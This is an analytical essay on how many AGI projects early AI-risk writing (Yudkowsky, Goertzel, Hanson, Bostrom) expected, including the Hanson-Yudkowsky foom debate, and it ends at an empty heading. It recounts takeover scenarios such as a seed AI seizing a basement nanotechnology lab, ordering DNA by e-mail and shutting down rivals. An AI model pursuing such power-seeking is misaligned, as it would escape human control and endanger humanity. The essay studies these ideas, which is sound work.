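# How many serious AGI projects did early AI risk writing expect?

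## What was being counted: attempts, contenders and leaders

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason and act across most of the domains in which people can. Between 2000 and 2019, writers on its dangers usually pictured AGI as the work of one small team, or of a few teams racing each other. In their view, success would depend less on money than on insight, meaning a deep idea about how intelligence works that a project must have before it can succeed. Developers since 2020 have relied far more on scaling, which means improving models by training them with more computation, data and parameters on a largely known recipe. How many projects the early writers expected therefore depended partly on what they thought AGI would take. Their expectations are also hard to compare, because they counted different things in much the same words.

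### The vocabulary

The term "AGI" dates from 2002, according to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023). Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss coined it as the title for a book, published as *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007). They wanted a contrast with "narrow AI", programs that do only one thing, such as play chess or diagnose an illness. Definitions have varied since. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) requires reasoning across a wide range of domains, while *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* also requires some autonomy and the ability to adapt. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later collection, treat the exact definition as one of the questions the field has to settle. Any count of AGI projects depends on the definition, since a stricter one leaves fewer groups that aim at AGI.

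A seed AI is an AI that can improve its own design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who claimed to have invented the term, described such a program in a mailing-list message, *Re: AI* (Yudkowsky 1999), shortly before he became a research fellow of the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The program would understand its own source code and be able to rewrite both the code and the architecture. It would use each gain in intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reached the limits of the available hardware or became intelligent enough to create nanotechnology and with it what he called "rapid infrastructure".

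The loop in that description is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI's gains in ability help it make further gains. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further ways to improve, and would soon far surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, gives more ordinary reasons why an AI might pass the human level quickly, including extra hardware and the speed of transistors compared with neurons.

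Recursive self-improvement affects the number of projects because it changes how much a team has to build. If a program can keep improving itself, a small team needs to build only the first version, and the program does work that would otherwise take a large staff many years. The small team loses that advantage if the improvement stalls or requires ever more people and machines.

A rapid rise in ability might be confined to one project, which is called a local takeoff, or shared by many firms across an economy. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the likelihood of a local takeoff at length from late 2008, and LessWrong, a community site, has a guide to the debate. They used "foom" to mean a very fast local takeoff in which one AI recursively improves itself. The important comparison is between the speed of the rise and the gap between rivals. If an AI needs two weeks to go from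 human ability to something far beyond it, and the nearest competitor is four months behind, the leader will finish before the competitor starts. If the same rise takes ten years, a four-month gap hardly matters.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom called the most extreme result a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to permit complete world domination.

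### Forty, six and one

In a hypothetical year, forty groups announce that they are trying to build AGI. Six of them have the people, ideas and equipment for a realistic chance of being first, and one of the six is ahead of the others.

The figure of forty refers to declared projects, meaning groups that say they are trying to build AGI, whatever their means. Two graduate students with a web page count as one project, and so does a national laboratory. The figure of six refers to contenders, the projects with a realistic chance of being first, and the figure of one to leaders, though several projects can share the lead if they are close enough together. For recent years, "frontier developer" is the more useful term. It means an organisation whose best general model is close to the strongest in the world by some stated measure.

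One writer could report that dozens of groups are working on AGI, another that only a few are contenders, and both could be right about the same year. They would contradict each other only if the first meant that many groups could win, or the second that hardly any were trying. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) gives a count of at least 72 declared AGI projects at the end of 2020. That figure alone is not evidence against an author who expected a handful of contenders.

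A prediction that one project will reach AGI first is even weaker evidence of how many projects will try. Barring a tie, one project will be first however many compete. A forecast of a single dominant AI therefore doesn't imply that only one project will attempt to build AGI.

Contenders are the hardest of the three to count, because "realistic" implies a threshold without stating it. If the six share 90 per cent of the chance of being first and the other thirty-four split the rest equally, each of the thirty-four has about a 0.3 per cent chance. An author may count six contenders with a threshold of one per cent, but only two with a threshold of twenty per cent. Either count leaves out the thirty-four outsiders, which together have a ten per cent chance of producing the winner, a large omission for someone worried about a surprise.

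These counts can also change independently. If there are forty declared projects and six contenders, for example, and the leader publishes its central idea, the number of contenders may rise to fifteen within months while the number of projects stays at forty. If two groups with no real chance merge, the number of projects falls to thirty-nine and the other counts stay the same. If the leader pulls far enough ahead, it becomes the only contender, even though the other thirty-nine groups are still seriously trying.

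### Why the number mattered

Early writers on AI risk cared about the number of projects mainly because it affected how far ahead the winner would be, how carefully the competitors would work, and whether anyone could watch or restrain them.

Participants in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, debated how large a lead a project would need. They argued over an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this too demanding, since a team might dominate by matching a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave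 it smaller than the world's militaries. He accepted that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Otherwise, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

The group also tried historical cases, with less success. One participant cited the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others answered that disease had helped the Spaniards and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Another suggestion was the United States in 1945, when it had the first atomic bombs. KatjaGrace pointed out that the country was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside the bomb project could hardly have gained the same advantage for itself. The exchange leaves a gap in any argument that goes straight from "few teams" to "one ruler", because without a fast takeoff,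 few contenders may just mean a few large competitors.

Competition might also push teams to skimp on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that can gain speed by taking fewer precautions, and found that adding teams increases the danger in most circumstances. The exception arises when each team knows only its own ability. Only weak teams then take risks, and if ability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win. The teams in this model are all contenders, because each draws its ability from the same range and so starts with the same chance of winning. Thirty-four groups with almost no hope of winning would presumably not push other teams to cut corners, so a count of declared projects would overstate the competitive pressure.

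Agreement gets harder as the number of parties grows. Six projects form 15 pairs that might distrust each other, and forty form 780. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, and raise the possibility of agreements that would let teams keep more precautions than unrestrained competition allows. An inspector who wants to know who is about to succeed can concentrate on the six contenders, but one who wants to stop all work on AGI would have to find all forty declared groups and any undeclared ones.

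### Who was trying in the 2000s

In the 2000s the declared projects belonged to a small community outside mainstream AI. In "Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence", the opening chapter of their 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel recalled that general intelligence had been the field's original goal, but that few researchers still worked on it directly. They complained that this goal had a bad reputation, as if it were comparable to building a perpetual motion machine. According to the book's abstract, "only a small community" had concentrated on general intelligence. An online introduction of the same title treats this book, which the editors began compiling in 2001, as the start of AGI research as a separate field. A 2006 workshop led to another volume, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Wang, 2007).

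The designs had little in common. Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in the mid-1980s, employed a large trained staff to enter common-sense knowledge in logical form. Allen Newell's SOAR treated thinking as heuristic problem-solving, and a small but growing group at American universities continued to work on it. Pei Wang's NARS used his own logic for reasoning under uncertainty. Hugo de Garis wanted to evolve specialised neural circuits and combine them into a mind, while Jürgen Schmidhuber's OOPS searched through possible programs. Voss's a2i2 combined several neural-network learning methods. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin had worked together at the company Webmind, where Pennachin led research from 1998 to 2001. They went on to build Novamente, an attempt to combine ideas from many of these traditions in one framework.

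Some of these groups shared members. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) lists Wang among the leaders of the Novamente team, but he also had his own project, NARS, so a tally of designs would count him twice.

It was also not always clear which projects were still aiming at AGI. Pennachin and Goertzel judged that Cyc had drifted away from the goal, though a recent side project was meant to bring it back, and that SOAR had retreated into experiments with theories of limited domains. But the abstract of an October 2008 talk, *Contemporary Approaches to Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel 2008), lists SOAR and Cyc among current projects aimed specifically at AGI, along with newer ones such as LIDA, PolyScheme and Goertzel's own open-source system. If a well-informed participant could classify the same two projects differently in two texts, an outsider's count of declared projects will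 be uncertain by at least a few.

The number of contenders is even harder to establish. Most of the projects were at an early stage of engineering, and some existed only as designs. Pennachin and Goertzel gave their own approach "an excellent chance", but conceded in the same passage that researchers' intuitions about their own projects are highly chancy. They also noted that the approaches in the book contradicted one another, so a good percentage of the authors had to be significantly wrong. By the builders' own account, then, some of the attempts were unsound, though nobody could tell which.

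Most of these builders probably had little money, judging from the early state of the work and the low standing of the topic, but they did not think money was decisive. Their cautionary example was Japan's Fifth Generation Computer System project, which they described as an attempt to put all the pieces together and create true general intelligence. They thought it failed because it was pure engineering without an underlying theory of mind. That explanation favored people who had a theory but few other resources. Still, it shows why insight looked like the scarce resource at the time, and why it did not seem absurd to count a small team with a good idea as a contender.

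Some of the people who warned about AGI belonged to this same community. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* as a chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's book, and GreaterWrong's *Seed AI*, an undated wiki entry, lists the Singularity Institute among the organisations pursuing a seed AI. These writers based their picture of a typical project partly on people they knew and on their own plans. DeepMind, which combined deep learning with learning by trial and reward, started only in 2010.

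### Stated and implied numbers

A number should be attributed to an author only if the author stated it. Any other figure is an inference and should be labelled as one, with its evidence. The two are easy to confuse in Pennachin and Goertzel's chapter. Counting the active projects it mentions gives between ten and twenty, depending on how cases like SOAR are treated. That range is inferred from a list of names and can't be treated as their estimate of the field, because they warned that many more projects existed than they would mention. Their phrase "a small community" doesn't support any figure.

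A scenario may refer to "the team" because its author believed only one team could succeed, or just because one team makes the story simplest to tell. The singular implies a number only if an argument elsewhere in the text supports it, for instance that the first success would leave no time for another. Even then, a claim about the number of winners gives no figure for contenders or attempts.

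## Singularity Institute writing, 2000 to 2008: one small team with the right theory

The idea that one small team could build AGI comes largely from the early writing of the Singularity Institute, most of it by Yudkowsky. The institute later became known for this view, but Yudkowsky (2000) argued against it in *The Plan to Singularity*, which described how to bring about greater-than-human intelligence through a seed AI. He thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) dealt with "Friendly AI", meaning AI that acts for people's benefit and keeps doing so as it improves itself. Yudkowsky (2006) had a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* ready by August 2006, and it was published as a chapter in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008).

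### From an industry to a private team

The plan called for an AI industry. Volunteers would develop the core software in the open, as they had developed Linux, and companies would build products on it because it made programming cheaper. Yudkowsky expected many private organisations to try their own ideas, and he wanted them to contribute their improvements to the shared core. A dedicated project, perhaps a centralised one, would turn the best version into a seed AI only at the end. He rejected venture capital partly because an investor would probably insist on closed software, which would leave him with ten full-time developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers.

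Yudkowsky wanted to build AI before the arrival of nanotechnology, the building of devices atom by atom. He feared that its military use could wipe out humanity. At the current rate of progress, he thought nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2010, while AI would take until about 2020. So when he announced the plan on 1 January 2000, he set 2010 as the target date. In a race against nanotechnology, other AI groups are more of a help than a threat. He even hoped the industry would support different AI projects if his own final one failed.

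The institute was founded on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky then added a note to the plan saying that much of it was obsolete. The institute no longer intended to develop in the open. An AI industry might be unnecessary, and a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and might need fewer resources than he had thought. The industry plan would remain a fallback if the problem turned out to be harder.

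The better understanding was Yudkowsky's own theory. In May 2000 he released a new version of his design document. In the message announcing it to the mailing list, he wrote, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived," but conceded that he had published only the beginning. Some months later he wrote that he had stopped picturing a day when the whole human race would network its computers to build a seed AI, because he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers. Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, asked where he had written this up, and where the development, funding and staffing plans were.

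The note that changed the expected developer from an industry to a private team cites a design document but no working program. The idea of a small team therefore first appeared in this literature as one researcher's revised estimate about a problem nobody had solved, and he acknowledged that it might be wrong.

### What the team would need

The note gives no size for the private team. The figures for staff and money come from the original plan, in which the institute was to serve a much larger industry. Yudkowsky wrote that the institute could run one or two projects with at least two full-time developers on roughly $100,000 to $1 million. Around $10 million would support development teams and professional writers. With $100 million to $1 billion or more, he thought the institute should definitely reach its goal, possibly before nanotechnological war broke out. He warned that even the orders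 of magnitude were guesses.

Elsewhere in the plan he estimated that a couple of dozen people, some of them publicists, could probably achieve its goal given unlimited time. That count excludes the volunteers and companies that were to do much of the work. The estimate also shows that he expected money mainly to buy speed.

Yudkowsky thought the team might already own a powerful enough computer for the final run, or could rent one for a few days for a couple of million dollars. If no adequate machine existed, the researchers would keep working until somebody built a better supercomputer. He also wanted a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesis machine, so that a newly superhuman AI could start making things at once. By the 2008 chapter he had dropped even the laboratory, and imagined an AI that e-mails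 DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and finds someone to mix the products that arrive by post.

The final run was expected to happen quietly. In *>H: The next 100 months*, a scenario posted to a mailing list in late 1999, a seed AI at the Singularity Institute gets past its last bottleneck on 8 January 2008, and the only sign of this is on a screen in one room. An hour later, the AI takes control of the nanotechnology laboratory in the basement.

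Yudkowsky favored discretion because of the risk of public protest and regulation. He was much less worried about competitors. He planned to give his designs away, and said that anyone bright enough to build on them without his help was bright enough to work out their own strategy. But a quiet final run would complicate any count of projects, because outsiders could know that a group existed without knowing that it was about to succeed.

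### Why a few people might be enough

The argument for the small team starts from the claim that building a mind requires a theory nobody yet has. In the plan, Yudkowsky dismissed the hope that a few simple principles would suffice given enough hardware or knowledge, and said that building a seed AI would take a great deal of original design. He counted only Eurisko as an earlier attempt at an actual mind. Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, devised its own rules of thumb and applied them to tasks from game-playing to chip design. Yudkowsky found it comforting that there had been only one attempt, because it meant there was no long history of failure to explain.

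This count of one is stated explicitly, and it depends on a very strict test that excluded any program that captured just one facet of thought. A few years later, Pennachin and Goertzel, who let groups qualify by their aims, could mention more than ten active projects.

The need for a theory limits how many groups could succeed, but groups without one can still try. If anything, the lack of an accepted theory encourages attempts, because nobody can show a newcomer that his idea is wrong. Yudkowsky opened the 2008 chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it, so he evidently expected many people to make that mistake.

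Yudkowsky also believed a few exceptionally able people could find the theory. The plan quotes a quip by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that success would need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky thought some of this work might already be done, and hoped that another 0.3 Manhattan projects and one Drexler (Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology) would be enough. He aspired to be the Drexler himself. Taken literally, the quip is poor support for a small team, since three-tenths of the Manhattan Project is tens of thousands of people, but its serious claim is that genius is the scarce ingredient.

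If the necessary genius is rare, there will be few serious contenders, but they may still be hard to identify. Yudkowsky wrote that if his own ability fell short, the only course was to search as widely as possible and hope to find someone with that genius. He suggested looking among cognitive scientists and programmers, since he thought old ideologies had crippled academic AI. On that view, more attempts improve the odds that one of them has the right person.

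The argument also depends on extra staff and money making little difference, which the texts support less than one might expect. In January 2000 Yudkowsky wanted a thousand volunteers and thought a hundred times more money would get the work done sooner. His later note claims only that a private team may be sufficient, so a large team could still be faster.

Low cost by itself would increase the number of projects. If a few dozen people and a rented computer are enough, thousands of universities and companies and a fair number of rich individuals can afford to try. So the number of contenders would stay small only if few people had the necessary insight.

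The last claim is that the first working seed AI would outpace everyone else. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky treated a single seed AI as the default case and expected it to have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. He thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome and advised designers to prepare for one that took weeks or hours.

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky explained the suddenness by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's group started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies out if each fission causes, on average, slightly less than one more, and grows if it causes slightly more than one. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might likewise go from triggering 0.9994 further improvements per improvement to triggering 1.0006. Over ten thousand rounds, the lower figure shrinks an initial gain to about a four-hundredth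 of its size, while the higher one multiplies it by about four hundred.

The analogy shows how a small advance could produce a very large lead. It offers no evidence that AI research has such a threshold, or that the rounds would take minutes rather than months. Even if the analogy is right, it limits only the number of winners. The phrase "a brain in a box in a basement", from the later debate with Hanson, describes where the winner might be working but not how many other projects there would be.

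### Everyone, a majority, or one group

If the first success decides everything, then the important question for safety is who has to cooperate. In the 2008 chapter Yudkowsky sorted proposals for reducing risk by the number of people they depend on:

- A unanimous strategy needs everyone. A worldwide promise never to build AGI belongs here, because a single small group can defeat it by breaking the promise.
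- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the United Nations, and can survive a few who refuse.
- A local strategy needs one group with enough will, talent and funding to complete a particular task.

He considered unanimous strategies unworkable. He thought majoritarian ones sometimes succeed, but take decades and depend on luck. Local strategies seemed to him usually the most plausible. For example, he argued that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but far easier than pushing through a global political change.

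According to the chapter, a local success protects the rest of the world only under certain conditions. If the first powerful AI can't cause a global catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs can hold off a few hostile ones, then it is enough for most projects to behave well. Laws could help, for instance by requiring researchers to report publicly how they keep their systems safe. In this case, the number of projects and their average standard of care both matter a great deal.

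Yudkowsky gave more attention to the opposite case, which he called a first-mover effect. In that case, the first AI to pass some threshold can destroy humanity if it is hostile, or prevent any later hostile AI from doing so if it is Friendly. One careful team is then enough, whatever the others do, as long as it finishes first.

He described several ways this could happen, which assume quite different numbers of rivals. In one, AI projects are so sparse that no second AI reaches the threshold before the first is too powerful to oppose. In another, one AI solves the protein folding problem three days before its competitor, gets nanotechnology six hours before it, and uses those hours to shut the competitor down. A single AI wins in both, but only the first scenario requires few projects, so the chapter can't count as a forecast of a small number.

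The number of contenders matters because the careful team has to finish first. Among equally able teams, it wins half the time if there are two contenders and one time in six if there are six. To do better, it has to be much more able than the others or persuade them to be careful too. The Singularity Institute tried persuasion early on. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* carried Yudkowsky's announcement that the Singularity Institute was beginning to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects, though its long-term purpose was still to bring about the Singularity directly. This effort suggests that it thought other projects had a chance of finishing first.

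*Creating Friendly AI* gives a further reason to want a single winner. Yudkowsky imagined a series of seed AIs reaching superhuman ability during the century, each in charge of its own community. Most are good, and a few are evil but keep to themselves. He compared the process to turning over a deck of cards. Sooner or later the ace of spades comes up, which here means an AI that attacks everybody not yet behind strong defences. If each new AI had a five per cent chance of being an aggressor, for example, the chance of at least one among twenty would be about 64 per cent. Yudkowsky was arguing about how many independent AIs the world could safely contain, and he assumed that many projects would succeed if nobody prevented it.

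### Cheaper computers and less careful teams

In the same text, Yudkowsky worried that more computing power would allow less clever designers to succeed, which suggests that contenders might not stay scarce. In March 2001 a single chip performed about a billion operations per second, and he expected that figure to double every couple of years. He didn't think anyone knew how much computing power an AI would need, because the answer probably depended on how clever its designers were.

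He pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line, far above the human level in 2001 but slowly coming down. Below it was a row of peaks representing the best of "the current pack of AI projects". AI would arrive when the line touched the tallest peak.

More computing power may make AI easier to build, but it doesn't obviously make it easier to build a Friendly one, since that requires understanding. Alex_Altair's wiki entry on *Creating Friendly AI* summarises the point: powerful computers may let programmers with less understanding force their way to AI, while Friendly AI remains as hard as before. The 2008 chapter repeats the worry and gives natural selection as the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence through vast trial and error, with no understanding.

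This doesn't necessarily conflict with expecting a small number of projects at any one moment. If the leading project is well ahead of the next and takeoff is fast, it wins before a second project is capable of building AGI.

Over a longer period the conflict is real, because the need for insight limits the number of contenders only while computers are too weak to replace it. Each year that no project succeeds, less insight is required and more groups have enough of it. A prediction of few contenders based on this argument should therefore include a date, but Yudkowsky didn't say how fast the requirement would fall.

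The picture also implies that money matters. Yudkowsky drew one line for the insight needed across the whole field, but by his own reasoning a group with a thousand times more computing power than another would need less insight. Each project should therefore have its own line, lower for richer projects. He didn't draw that conclusion in his discussion of the falling line, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small team with the right theory has little to fear from a large one without it.

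In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky doubted that AI would be easy when it finally arrived, because some parties would be making a tremendous effort and one of them would succeed as soon as such an effort was enough. That effort might still come from a dozen gifted people, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a company or government that outspends everyone else. He wrote of parties in the plural, though his reasoning also suggests a modest number of contenders at the moment of success, since most groups would still find the job too hard.

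### Goertzel and open development

Goertzel knew this work well. He wrote a line of praise for the front of *Creating Friendly AI* while he was chief technology officer of Webmind, and he later led AGI projects of his own. He also took up the open-source approach that Yudkowsky had dropped. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Pitt thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a Friendly AGI, and looked for ways to improve the odds. They recommended that the early stages of self-improvement go slowly, with people closely involved, and that developers create a community of AGIs that support one another.

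The paper came out four years after Yudkowsky's chapter, so it is only indirect evidence of what Goertzel expected in the early 2000s, though he already had an open-source system in 2008. A community of AGIs also doesn't necessarily mean several projects, since one project could build all of them. The open code more clearly raises the count, because anyone who copies it and starts a separate version adds a declared project. That project begins with the original group's main ideas, so it may be a contender from the start. Yudkowsky's team would have kept its code private, although he had already put part of the theory on the web.

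## The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, 2008 to 2011: ten insights or thousands

A project that keeps its code private gains little if rivals soon find the same ideas or copy them. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who had earlier spent nine years in AI research, disagreed mainly about how long one project could stay ahead. They debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, mostly in November and December 2008, and again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital on 29 June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, some of their comments on each other's posts, and a transcript of the Jane Street debate.

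In "Setting the Stage", Hanson gave less than a one per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's figure was above ten per cent. They agreed on much else, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that one way to build it was by hand, from a few big insights and many small ones, but they disagreed about how much the big insights would contribute.

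Yudkowsky's ten and Hanson's thousands are numbers of insights, and neither man forecast how many AGI projects there would be. The number of insights affects the number of projects, because a dozen people can hope to find several of ten missing ideas but not to make thousands of small improvements. But estimating the number of projects also requires assumptions about secrecy and about how much one project can borrow from another, and much of the debate was about those assumptions.

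### The team in the basement

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky described the scenario he usually had in mind, borrowing the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement". A programming team comes up with some new deep insights and combines them with what other scientists have published. The team works in its basement for a while and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, which starts the takeoff. Yudkowsky expected the team to look a lot like the would-be AGI teams of 2011, apart from its insights.

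The basement team needs to keep only part of the knowledge to itself. Yudkowsky tentatively suggested that one group might have five private insights while industry published another ten, without quite realising that it mattered who had them. On those figures, anyone who read the literature would already have two-thirds of what was needed. Hanson compared the team to Captain Nemo, who invents a whole submarine technology with a few companions on an island, but this is a little unfair to a team that draws on everyone else's published work. Relying on published work also makes close rivals more likely, because groups that start from the same ten ideas differ only in the last five. A group with three or four of those might find the rest before the leader finished.

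At Jane Street, Yudkowsky estimated that AI needed about ten more insights. He gave Judea Pearl's work on causality as an example of one insight. He reached the figure by looking through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and comparing what researchers understood with what they didn't. He was sure the number was more than one and less than a thousand, and thought it was probably less than a hundred. He admitted the judgement was intuitive and hard to quantify.

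To support it, he argued that the brain's design has to be fairly simple. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of data, most of which he thought was almost certainly junk, and its thirty thousand or so genes have to specify the whole body. That doesn't leave much room for a thousand deep mathematical principles. But the genome's size only limits how long a description of the design can be, and a short description can still take a very long time to find. The argument also leaves out whatever a person learns after birth, which Hanson thought was a large part of what makes a mind useful.

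Yudkowsky assumed that many groups were trying to build AGI. He wrote about the wide variety of designs at every AGI conference he had attended, and in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" he complained that all sorts of factions in AI had tried for decades to build intelligence without understanding it. He expected nearly all such attempts to fail, and the basement team was just the one that happened to succeed.

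Yet Yudkowsky didn't think a team had to understand intelligence fully to succeed. "What I Think, If Not Why", a list of his positions, describes a default case in which researchers with shallow insights build an AI that isn't Friendly, and it improves itself haphazardly until it is smart enough to do so properly. A list of contenders that included only teams with a good theory would therefore miss the ones he feared most. The figure of ten insights is also harder to interpret, because a reckless team might succeed with fewer.

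### Big rocks and governments

Yudkowsky doubted that money could replace understanding. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" he mocked people who imagine "hitting the AI problem with a really big rock". One acquaintance insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and would arrive as soon as somebody was willing to spend it. Another proposal he listed was to raise enough venture capital for a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the most advanced neural networks on it. That proposal is close to scaling, although it didn't include training on more data.

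But he conceded in the same post that enough brute force could make up for a lack of insight. He wrote that copying a human brain from detailed scans would eventually work, and so would evolving an AI, though that might require a computer the size of the Moon. As with his earlier worry about cheaper computers, a shortage of insight would hold projects back only until someone had the resources to succeed without it.

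Hanson replied that insight is easy to overrate as well as underrate. He argued that some systems are just a mass of details, and mastering them means mastering the details. He thought anyone relying on future insights should ask how often they occur and how many are needed, and he didn't find the record encouraging. Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing whether compact insights exist from whether a group of a given size can find them in a reasonable time.

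The number of contenders depends on the answer to the second question, which the figure of ten doesn't provide. Suppose the whole field finds one insight as large as Pearl's every five years. A team with five that nobody else had would have matched twenty-five years of the field's work. If such insights came every few months, a small team could plausibly be several ahead, but Yudkowsky didn't say how often they come.

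An audience member at Jane Street asked whether governments might develop AI in secret. Yudkowsky said that, as far as he could tell, nothing happens when a government tries to develop AI, though this might change over the next few decades. He thought the hard part was finding bright enough researchers and letting them work on the real problem, whereas government grants pushed them towards work that would produce a good progress report in two years. He also thought that the most senior people in AI had often become senior by spending the longest time failing to build it.

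Hanson agreed that governments too often try to grab a technology before it is ready. But he made an exception for total war, when a country would be wise to keep secret a technology with strong military uses and few others. Neither he nor Yudkowsky discussed whether a government could become a contender by buying more computers than any private team could afford, perhaps because both thought of AI as a research problem.

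### Engelbart and the thousands of small insights

Hanson had opened the 2008 exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance. UberTool's plan is like the basement team's but without AI, so anyone who finds it absurd has to explain why the team's plan is not.

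The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart led a skilled team for many years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. He had a long head start in one of the most general technologies of the century, and he had his team improve the tools it worked with. Yet in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.

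In "Friendly Teams", Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. To be effective, most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use the tools.

One failure can't prove much, especially since the team lost its funding and nobody knows what it would have done with another ten years of support. Hanson could answer that a team with radically productive tools wouldn't have run short of money. Yudkowsky thought the feedback in Engelbart's case was too weak. Better software made the team somewhat more productive but didn't change its members' brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the program it thinks with. If that difference is decisive, Engelbart's career is weak evidence about AI. Hanson granted that this was a new factor, but pointed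 out that dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and growth had jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times.

### Architecture or content

Hanson eventually traced the disagreement to how much architecture matters relative to content. He used "architecture" to mean the few basic features of a system that everything else depends on, and "content" to mean the many small features that one can add or replace separately. He thought minds owe most of their power to content.

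At Jane Street, Hanson compared intelligence to a city. New York has roads and subways in the wrong places, but few people would move to a better-planned city in the desert, because New York's value comes from the many people already there and the many particular things they do. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. He noted that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as humans and about a quarter of the brain volume, yet none has become a scientist, even when raised by people. A modest change in the brain therefore seems to have made an enormous difference. Hanson replied that the decisive change might have been language, which let humans build up knowledge over generations, and that this had happened only once, in one species.

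Hanson and Yudkowsky both admired Lenat's Eurisko but drew different lessons from it. It had an elegant design and could modify itself, but its progress petered out. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and turned to collecting knowledge for Cyc. Hanson accepted this diagnosis. Yudkowsky answered that Cyc still hadn't taken off after many years of added knowledge, which counted slightly against the theory. Hanson replied that nobody had ever known how much knowledge would be enough, so Cyc might simply need more. As Yudkowsky complained, that defence is hard to refute, but his own appeal to missing insights has the same weakness, because any AGI project's failure can be blamed on one more missing insight.

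In "Wrapping Up", Hanson considered a basement scenario in which a system finds twenty insights, each of which doubles its effectiveness and makes it just good enough to find the next. Together they would improve the system by a factor of about a million (2 to the power of 20). He thought this was nowhere near enough to take over the world, so the scenario would need many more insights or much more powerful ones. A few days later he put the necessary growth at over twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week.

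Yudkowsky thought that was the wrong target. He expected that it would take some number of years to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement to reach nanotechnology, with more growth after that. Hanson's twenty doublings amount to a factor of about a million, or six orders of magnitude. That is the top of Yudkowsky's range, so by Yudkowsky's figures it would be enough for the AI to get its decisive technology. The gap between their figures is partly a matter of definition, because Hanson was counting total economic capacity and Yudkowsky was not.

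Yudkowsky's ten insights are what people still have to discover before they can build the AI, while Hanson's twenty are improvements that the project and its AI would find afterwards. When Hanson said at Jane Street that the scenario needed a whole series of architectural breakthroughs, Yudkowsky replied that one or two might be enough.

Hanson's evidence came partly from economics. He wrote that studies of innovation find that most of the value comes from many small improvements. In AI, he had seen researchers rearrange the same few architectural ideas under new names. In "Debating Yudkowsky", written after the Jane Street debate, he added that most AI successes came when hardware got cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. He also thought the most recent big successes owed a lot to combining many small contributions, as IBM's quiz-playing program Watson had done.

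This argument is a good case against a single small team, but it doesn't show there would be many contenders. If success depends on thousands of details, a group that already has a large base of content can add to it faster, just as a big city attracts more people than a small one. Such a field might have dozens of competitive firms or just three. Hanson imagined many developers competing for market share, but that depends on whether they can use each other's work.

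### Designs that could not exchange parts

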